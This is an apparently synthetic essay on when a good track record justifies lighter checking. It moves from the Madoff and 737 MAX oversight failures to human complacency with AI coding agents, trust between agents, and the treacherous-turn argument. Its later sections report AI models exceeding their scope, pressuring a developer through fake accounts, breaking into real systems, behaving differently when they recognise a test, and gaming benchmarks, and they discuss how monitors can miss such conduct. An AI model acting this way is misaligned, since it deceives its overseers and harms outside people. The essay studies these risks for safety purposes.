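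The 1992 shortcut also makes most sense if nobody imagined that Madoff would alter the records. Depository Trust Company records are useful as a check on Madoff because they come from a third party, but staff got them from Madoff himself. Kotz didn't explain in his testimony why they did so, and he gave several causes for the later failures that were unrelated to reputation. Managers cared about the number of examinations completed. Teams were inexperienced and looked mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. Outside experts who reviewed the examinations for the SEC's inspector general found that planning documents were inadequate or missing.

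These causes explain the unsent letter to the NASD better than awe of Madoff does. Staff expected to receive a huge amount of data, but Kotz pointed out that they would have received very little because Madoff was not making the trades he claimed. Two offices were also examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until he told one of them. Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of senior officials protecting Madoff.

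Several private firms looked into Madoff, saw the same warning signs as the SEC, and decided not to invest. They knew his reputation and, unlike the SEC, had no legal power to demand documents. It was therefore possible to suspect the fraud despite his reputation, at least for people who asked whether his results were possible and had money to lose if they weren't.

Madoff's reputation probably explains why staff believed him, while poor planning and pressure to finish explain why nobody made them test that belief. Much of his reputation came from his share-trading business, which was real, and people extended that trust to another business whose trades were fake.

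The third step of trust laundering took place outside the SEC. Madoff told hesitant investors that the regulator had examined him, and this reassured some of them. One experienced hedge fund investor told Kotz he had been certain Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme. He had seen the detailed complaint that the investment analyst Harry Markopolos sent to the SEC, and assumed the SEC would have caught any such fraud.

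Suppose an investor began with a 5% suspicion that Madoff was a fraud. If five independent reviews would each have caught a fraud 70% of the time, five clean results would cut that suspicion to about 1 in 8,000. If none of the reviews tested whether he was really trading, the suspicion should have stayed close to 5%. Investors knew that the reviews had taken place but didn't know what the reviewers had left out.

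### Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified that the aircraft met its safety rules, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. According to Good Morning America, critics said this delegation created a conflict of interest.

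The arrangement resembles trust laundering in some ways. A company must show that it is qualified before the FAA will delegate to it, and it then does part of the regulator's checking itself. Airlines and passengers see the same certificate whoever did the checking. The delegated checks are still required, but they are done by people who work for the company they are checking and may share its assumptions. If Boeing's engineers expect pilots to recognise an MCAS failure quickly, and its certification staff simply adopt that expectation, the staff's approval adds no new evidence.

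Delegation also made it easier for the FAA to lose track of design changes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about a major revision to MCAS, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

It is less clear that Boeing's good record caused any of this. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors that congressional investigators identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. Confidence in Boeing's past compliance is not among them, although it may have made that influence easier to accept.

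Boeing's compliance record also had faults. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle several FAA enforcement cases and promised to improve its internal controls. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority staff prepared, covers a settlement between Boeing and the FAA in its background chapter. If delegation had depended mainly on a clean record, the settlement would have given the FAA a good reason to take work back.

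Law and resources explain the delegation better. Good Morning America describes the programme as mandated by Congress, and the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do all the work itself. Boeing was also under commercial pressure to match a rival plane, the Airbus A320neo. Concealment matters too, because a regulator that relies on a company's staff for information is easy to mislead, but it is closer to deception than to trust laundering.

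Past success more clearly influenced how the FAA classified the aircraft. The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, and the rules let many unchanged parts keep their earlier approval. This can be sensible for a part that has flown safely for decades in the same conditions. But MCAS was new to the 737, so the older aircraft's record provided no evidence about whether MCAS was safe.

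The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report as calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that the Boeing 737 MAX had been "compliant and not safe". His remark points to a weakness that would have remained even if FAA engineers had done all the certification work, because a certificate shows only that an aircraft passed the required tests, and those tests can miss hazards.

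### The case for checking proven actors less

Checking all firms equally wastes inspectors' time. Suppose a regulator can inspect 100 of 1,000 firms a year. Of the 900 firms with good records, 1% are breaking the rules, compared with 20% of the 100 firms with bad records. The regulator would find about three offenders by choosing firms at random and 20 by visiting all the firms with bad records. If it used 20 of those visits on firms with good records instead, it would still find about 16.

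Research on workplace safety supports this reasoning. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied a programme in which the American workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries, and that choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well.

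That is good evidence for moving inspectors away from workplaces that are likely to be safe. But it concerns fairly common harms, which usually leave an injured worker who can report them. It is much weaker evidence about frauds that stay hidden or disasters that happen once in 30 years, because past cases do little to help an inspector predict either.

Lighter checks can also be a reward. In the earlier formula, a self-interested treasurer steals when the sum she could take is greater than $e \times F$, the chance of exposure times what she would lose. Suppose she could gain 100 dollars by padding a bill, and the penalty if the board caught her were 500 dollars. She stays honest if the board checks half of all bills, because she expects to lose 250 dollars by cheating, but she cheats if it checks only 5%, because the expected loss is then 25 dollars.

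Suppose being an approved payer saves her trouble worth 3,000 dollars over the coming years, and she would lose that status if the board caught her. At a 5% checking rate, her expected loss is 5% of 3,500 dollars, or 175 dollars, so she stays honest with a tenth as many checks. The economist Winston Harrington made a similar argument about environmental regulation in 1988, showing that the threat of closer inspection can keep firms compliant when fines alone are too small. The reward works only while the temptation is below 175 dollars, so it doesn't protect the million.

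Skipping a check can be sensible even for someone who expects a few frauds. Kadens notes that English merchants could sue afterwards instead of spending time and money investigating every buyer. That works if the loss is bearable, the culprit can be found and a court can get the money back. In the Moxon case, the court ordered the defendants to repay the creditors with interest. Some of Madoff's victims lost their retirement savings and had no realistic way to earn them again.

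The cost of the check matters too. The SEC received thousands of tips a year and could not pursue all of them, but its staff had already spent years on Madoff, and the missing step was a letter. The committee's chairman put the theft at $50 billion. Assuming that sending the letter and reading the reply would have cost $10,000 in staff time and would certainly have exposed him, skipping it made sense only if the chance of fraud was below 1 in 5 million. No reputation could justify that much confidence after six complaints.

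Lighter checks are therefore reasonable when the new act resembles the recorded ones, the possible loss is small enough to recover from, and failures would come to light in some other way. Some random checks must also continue, because otherwise reduced checking can hide failures and so appear to justify further reductions. The treasurer's ordinary bills can meet these conditions if the board asks suppliers to confirm what they received and occasionally verifies that a supplier exists, but the million-dollar transfer does not. The board should record in its accounts which payments it left unchecked, or next year's auditor will count them as evidence that the treasurer needs even less checking.

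## How trust in AI agents grows with use

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. People who delegate to an agent decide which of these actions it may take without asking. Most of the evidence on how they decide comes from programming, where a developer describes a task and an agent carries it out in many small steps. The developer can approve every step, or turn off approval requests and let the agent act on its own authority.

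The finished code doesn't show everything the agent did. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Months of reliable code therefore give a developer a track record for the agent's code, but not necessarily for its other actions.

### People watch reliable machines less closely

Pilots and plant operators supervised automated systems long before AI agents existed, and researchers worried that they would pay less attention to equipment that nearly always worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant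 in some conditions, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes in others. People were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant, so a steady record apparently lowers attention even when the record isn't especially good.

Researchers use the term "complacency" for poor vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", a definition cited by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation. Someone with other work to do should check a system less often if it rarely fails, so paying less attention is complacent only when attention falls further than the evidence supports.

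### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest set of data on AI agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. At that time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

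Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users save their attention for the few steps that need it. But they may instead have become complacent, and stopped checking the agent's work while interrupting more for other reasons.

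Users may become complacent even though they interrupt more as they gain experience. New users can stop a bad action by refusing the agent's request to take it, so experienced users could interrupt more and still stop fewer bad actions. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they supply missing context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

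The experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

Some of the growing trust seems to have been warranted. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among all users, the longest turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests better models were not the only cause.

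To tell whether experienced users are supervising agents better or have become complacent, researchers would need to know what users miss. They could follow the same people over time and record which harmful actions the agent attempted, how serious each was and whether the user stopped it. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions, two of them serious. A new user who skims every request might catch 20% of each kind, stopping an average of two actions, 0.4 of them serious. An experienced user who watches only for serious trouble might stop one serious action and no others, preventing more harm despite stopping fewer actions.

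### What people miss

Researchers can also plant a dangerous action and see who stops it. Anthropic commissioned such a test before it changed Claude Code's default settings in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw an approval request for a plainly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

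Fifty harmless requests don't justify that fall in attention. By the rule of three, the chance that the next request is dangerous could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound), which is far too high if the command could destroy a database. The growing record explains only part of the inattention, though, because most of it was there from the beginning.

The testers were not risking their own work, and developers may check requests more carefully when the actions could damage their own projects. The test also covered only approval requests, not the watching and interrupting that Anthropic attributes to experienced users. The results suggest that people who turn off approval requests are giving up a weak safeguard, but not that they replace it with a better one.

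Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who refuses only dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which is more revealing. They evidently do object when they can judge what they are shown, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

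The new default replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic benefits commercially if its agents can work without interruption, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users stop checking an agent's actions because they are tired of approval requests, whether or not they think the agent is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and some users did this to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because they include only cases where something went wrong. They do suggest that approval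 requests are like an alarm that people learn to ignore because it nearly always sounds for nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would wear reviewers down in this way.

Whether it is sensible to skip reading a request depends on the action, as it did with the treasurer's payments. Suppose that reading a request properly takes ten seconds, worth about 17 cents of a developer's time, and would catch any problem. If the worst outcome is a repair costing five dollars, skipping is reasonable when the chance of trouble is below about 3%. If the command could destroy data worth 50,000 dollars, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 300,000.

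Automatic approval applies the same rule to reversible and irreversible actions. In Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, someone who has approved 1,000 actions has seen only about eight irreversible ones. Even if all eight went well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for irreversible actions is 31%.

### How developers check an agent's work

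People who review AI agents' finished code also approve more of it with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments became about a fifth less frequent. Over roughly the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

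Yu and colleagues think habit is the likelier explanation, partly because reviewers who were rationally updating their trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But a reviewer with good reason to expect sound code should spend less time on it, and better code leaves less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, whereas improvements in the agents would have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. They had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

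Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code often give its actions less scrutiny. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than the rest. The amount of autonomy granted varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that it depends more on temperament or habit than on the task. However, the sample was not representative, and people may misreport their habits.

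When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, most wanted agents to be reliable. But in more than half of the answers, they also asked for something a longer record of success would not provide: limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

Interviews give a closer view of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, which counts against the idea that experienced users replace approvals with live monitoring. However, they gave their agents fairly small tasks, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four rules of thumb:

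- The agent did what its plan said it would do.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look is enough to spot problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

These rules save a lot of time and often give the right answer. But an agent can depart from its plan, and test results are only as reliable as the tests, which the agent may have written itself. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is even riskier, because the developer is least able to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

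Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Goldman's argument about dependent witnesses implies that their agreement is little extra evidence that they are right if both agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

Some developers checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One let agents work freely on prototypes, and another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

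The evidence is therefore fairly strong that people become complacent when they approve one routine action after another. It is much weaker for experienced users who have switched to watching the agent and interrupting it, because none of these studies measured what those users miss.

### An experiment on trust between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each has to decide how much of the others' work to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this with a game in which checking has a price:

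1. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows only the puzzle that gives its own part. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.
2. In each round, an agent can pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself.
3. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, one agent dies at random.
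4. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

Three of the agents run on the AI model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script, so Chen could decide when it gave a wrong answer.

Some models check often, regardless of who their partners are. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but carried nothing over from earlier games. If the version with memory checks less, the difference comes from what it learned in earlier games. Chen calls this reduction in checking "trust" and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

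| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was always right, the four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, and the two smaller models cut theirs by less. The drop reflects trust in the whole team, not only in D. Without memory, only about a quarter of Opus's checks were on D's puzzle, so most of the checks it dropped must have been on other teammates.

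After D made a mistake in the first game, before it had any record, four of the six models checked more throughout the ten reliable games that followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no memory, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. In another version, D failed twice after three reliable games, and the average number of checks then rose to 2.51 for Opus and 2.87 for Sonnet. Failures could therefore undo trust that had already formed.

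After a single early mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the team.

Models checked D less once it was reliable, but the decline was slower than with a perfect partner, and within the 11 games most models did not get down to the level they had reached with that partner. The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but 24% when D failed in the first and fifth. Treating these records differently may be reasonable even though both contain two failures, because consecutive failures can point to a lasting fault, while scattered ones look more like bad luck.

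Agents could only infer D's mistakes, either when someone checked D's puzzle and got a different answer or when an agent died after submitting a wrong password. A team that stopped checking could therefore learn of a mistake only through a death. The treasurer's board similarly had less warning of mistakes when it sampled fewer of her payments.

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every version of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking everyone, scored lowest, and in the versions where D failed, 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible would not be a good safety policy. That is sensible when delay is dangerous and partners are mostly reliable, as in this game, where D failed at most three times. But D never built up trust in order to betray it, so the game doesn't test how these models would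 cope with a partner like Sobel's enemy. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran only five or ten series of games for each model and pattern of failures.

### Who bears an agent's reputation

D was the same partner in every game, but an agent on the open internet can keep its name while everything behind the name changes. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models therefore can't support the kind of reputation system that works for people.

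Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a reputation system. The rated actor must persist over time, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Both the actor and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe it. The actor must suffer from a bad reputation and find it hard to take a new identity, and others must learn from its punishment. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why AI agents don't meet these conditions.

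Hu and colleagues' first premise is that an agent has no fixed boundary. It combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a known failure, but its operator switched to a new model 200 tasks ago. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03% based on the full record, but 1.5% based on the new model's tasks alone. As one remedy, Hu and colleagues suggest tying the record to the exact configuration and resetting it after any change, but it is hard to say how small a change should count.

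They also argue that an agent has no consistent character. A different instruction can make the same model behave very differently, and its behaviour can drift during ordinary conversations. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts, but people's behaviour also depends on their situation, so the difference is one of degree. The record of a fixed configuration can still help predict how it will handle similar tasks at similar stakes.

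The third premise is that punishment doesn't teach an agent a lasting lesson. Using a model doesn't change its parameters, and an operator can erase the agent's stored memory, so a bad rating doesn't deter it. If that is right, reputation can't discipline the agent, but it can still inform the people who use it, just as engineers learn from a pump's record.

Finally, copying an agent costs almost nothing. An operator can replace an agent that has a bad reputation, or build a good reputation quickly. An agent that completed one tiny transaction every ten seconds would have a record of 1,000 in under three hours. Customers could respond by giving newcomers no credit or by demanding a deposit like the treasurer's bond. Hu and colleagues accept that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

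Most of these difficulties are smaller if the reputation belongs to the operator. A company can continue to exist, remember its past and lose customers even if it replaces all its software. Hu and colleagues concede that this works when the operator is identifiable, as with today's commercial AI services. They expect it to work less well when agents pass tasks down long chains of other agents, and not at all for agents that no one controls.

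Even a cautious operator with a good reputation needs some way to make its agent act safely. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the threat of a lawsuit can influence a company but does not deter its agent at the moment of action, the way fear of dismissal might deter a treasurer. The company has to act beforehand by restricting the agent's access, requiring approvals and keeping logs. On this view, people should trust or distrust the company, the agent and these controls as a whole, as they trust a doctor partly because of the hospital.

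Agents themselves can give too much weight to a model's name. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested agents that assign work to other agents, one of which had a risky goal. Changing the displayed model name or family affected which agent got the work and whose answer prevailed. The coordinating agent often relied on the risky one even after another agent had contradicted it. In further tests with one coordinating model, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Proving that the labels were genuine led to more harmful outcomes, perhaps because the coordinator then gave more weight to the name and less to the evidence about the task.

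## What an AI model's good behaviour so far shows about higher stakes

Suppose an AI agent has completed 10,000 tasks without incident, and its operator has never changed its model, instructions or tools, so the whole record belongs to one actor. None of those tasks gave it the chance to do much damage. The operator now wants to let it run a company's servers without supervision, where it could do enormous damage. Some AI researchers think the record is almost no evidence of how the agent would use its new power.

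### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a hostile AI system would pass a test in which it was confined, watched, and released only if it cooperated. It would want to get out, so it would cooperate while it was weak. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point at which it becomes strong enough to stop cooperating and does so. Until then, friendly and hostile systems behave the same way, as the friend and the enemy do in Sobel's model when the later stakes are large enough.

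Bostrom also imagines a scenario in which early AI systems cause accidents, smarter ones cause fewer, and after some decades people conclude from this record that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion fits all their data, but the data include only systems too weak to gain anything by turning on their owners.

A system can turn on people without having deceived them. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by being helpful. Once it is clever enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere because it had the same goal throughout and being helpful was then the best way to achieve it.

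### Generalization without room for mistakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more careful version in 2025, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, developers will give a model options that could lead to a catastrophe, and will rely on its motives to make it turn them down.
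2. They can't find out whether it would by offering it those options, because if it accepted, the test would be the catastrophe.
3. Their evidence therefore has to come from safe situations, which differ from the dangerous ones at least in how much harm the model could do.
4. A capable model may notice that difference and behave accordingly.

Developers can avoid this problem by withholding the dangerous options. A model that only suggests code for a person to read and run doesn't need motives as good as those of a model that runs the servers. But withholding dangerous options gets harder as models become more capable. Carlsmith points out that a system with enough skill at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to, so more capable models need more testing but can be tested safely in fewer ways. Developers also can't create some of the situations they might want to test, such as one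 in which someone has really cured cancer or broken a widely used kind of encryption.

People can sometimes predict behaviour in a situation they haven't tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. In both cases, people knew a good deal about why things had gone well before, and the treasurer's board needed the same kind of knowledge. A model also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, rather than in every conceivable one.

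Much therefore depends on whether the model is misleading its testers. Carlsmith notes that few sciences face this problem, since "usually, the thing you're studying isn't trying to make you wrong". The Ariane 4 software, for example, could not deceive its testers, and a simulation of the new trajectory would have exposed its hidden limit. Carlsmith thinks the rest of the problem would be much easier if developers could be sure that a model was not faking good behaviour. They could then study how its behaviour changes from one safe situation to another and look for whatever might go wrong in a dangerous one.

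Even when a model isn't faking good behaviour, testers can misjudge it because they may not be able to tell whether its work is right. If they reward work that only looks right, they may teach the model to cheat where nobody can tell. Carlsmith adds that how much follows from this is an open question, because a model that cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to seize power when it can.

If a model behaves well when it first has dangerous options, that is real evidence that the developer's methods work. But a stronger model with a wider range of options is a new test, which the developer again has to pass on the first try.

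### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes the fourth step plausible. It weakens the evidence if the model behaves better in tests than it would elsewhere, as Volkswagen's diesels did in laboratory emissions tests, but not if the model behaves the same either way.

How much it matters that a model can recognise tests depends on which cues reveal them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would misbehave in 10% of the tests it mistook for real situations and in none that it recognised as tests. A safe model would never misbehave. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous after a run of tests without misbehaviour.

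| What a dangerous model would recognise | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | under 1 in 3 million | practically zero |
| Nine tests in ten, independently | 0.37% | under 1 in 2 million |
| Either all of them (30% chance) or none | 0.30% | 0.30% |

If a model recognises 90% of tests, the developer can compensate by running more, since about one in ten will still go unrecognised. But more tests of the same kind don't help if one shared clue might give them all away, even if the chance of that is below 90%. In that case, the developer would learn more from a few tests built in different ways than from another thousand similar ones.

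A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, much like the pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils. Newer models behaved better in later testing. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models were aware of the evaluation, and the clean runs can't settle the question if both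 explanations predict them.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real outside organisations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what Claude would do if it knew the systems were real, but they are strong evidence that a model can do real damage while it thinks nothing is at stake.

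Training makes the problem worse because developers use test results to decide what to train next. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether models behave as intended. She says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

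### Why the record may be worth more than this

The models in these incidents did not behave like Bostrom's patient system. A system biding its time would avoid attracting attention with fake accounts and break-ins, so open misbehaviour is evidence against perfect concealment. The effect can be large. Suppose a developer starts with these beliefs about a model:

- There is a 90% chance that it is safe, in which case it would overstep in 1% of runs of some exercise.
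- There is a 9% chance that it openly breaks rules to finish its tasks, and would overstep in half of the runs.
- There is a 1% chance that it is patiently hiding bad intentions, and would overstep in 0.1% of runs.

The model then oversteps in the first run. The chance that it is the patient kind falls from 1% to about 0.02%, but the chance that it is safe also falls, from 90% to 17%. The developer should now be 83% sure that it breaks rules openly. The reply therefore weakens the case for fearing a treacherous turn, but only because the model has lost the clean record on which the original argument was based. An open rule-breaker has the considerable advantage of being easier to catch and correct, but nobody would trust it with the servers.

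A model could cut corners openly on a hacking exercise and still hide something else, and one that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hide anything. But if models were already good at concealment and inclined to it, we would not expect to have seen years of visible, clumsy misbehaviour. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned, though he remains very worried about future ones.

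#### Rerunning the same model

A developer can also test a model in a way that no employer could test a treasurer, by presenting the same temptation thousands of times and clearing the model's memory after each attempt. If the model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The developer can then change one detail of the situation at a time to find the cause.

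Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how powerful testing AI behaviour in safe situations could be. He imagines a button that summarises a model's behaviour across every situation that is safe to test, which researchers could press after each change to its training. AI systems could do much of the work at computer speed. Psychologists, by comparison, have had to study people through slow, expensive experiments that are rightly subject to ethical limits. He suspects it may not be very hard to reach a point where we trust an AI of roughly human ability more than we trust a human to reject an option to take over the world. He acknowledges that this is a low bar, since few of us would want to offer a human that option either.

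He doesn't think behaviour alone will be enough, because a competent schemer would behave just like a safe model on every press of the button. So it matters that researchers can partly see inside a model. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. Like reading the treasurer's diary, either could reveal a difference between two models that behave identically.

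Neither is reliable enough yet to settle the question. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Carlsmith says that researchers are far from understanding models thoroughly enough to be confident they have missed nothing, and that more advanced systems may think in concepts people can't follow. But imperfect tools can still be useful. If an inspection would catch a faking model half the time and rarely flags a safe one, a clean result roughly halves the chance that the model is faking, which a thousand tests that the model recognised as tests could not do.

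#### Harm that builds up

Many disasters give warning, unlike a treacherous turn, which is a single sudden failure. The space shuttle's O-rings had been damaged on seven flights before the Challenger disaster. If an AI system needed 20 steps to do serious harm, and monitors had a 10% chance of catching each step, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. Incidents like those at AISI also lead people to change what they allow. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

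If the harm takes one step, however, the same monitors have a 10% chance of catching it. The steps also stop being independent if the system acts only when it expects to go undetected. The reply is therefore strong for slow, reversible harms, but much weaker for the high-risk actions about which a board would most like reassurance.

*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) records a disagreement about how much danger remains if models behave well nearly all the time. Rohan Subramani puts about 90% on the claim that today's AIs do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs and, if that is true now, 80% on it staying true until early superintelligence. He still thinks rare bad behaviour could leave more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have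 large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about today's AIs would also be true of human slaves. This is a good question because slaves may do what their owners intend almost every day without sharing any of their aims.

### How developers use the record

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial run of the kind of safety argument it expected to need for more dangerous models. The argument concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

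The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, checked the argument using unpublished evidence from Anthropic as well as the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the rating but not with all the reasons for it. Anthropic had leaned heavily on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's conduct. The reviewers thought that evaluation awareness might have affected these tests more than Anthropic allowed, for reasons that had to do with training:

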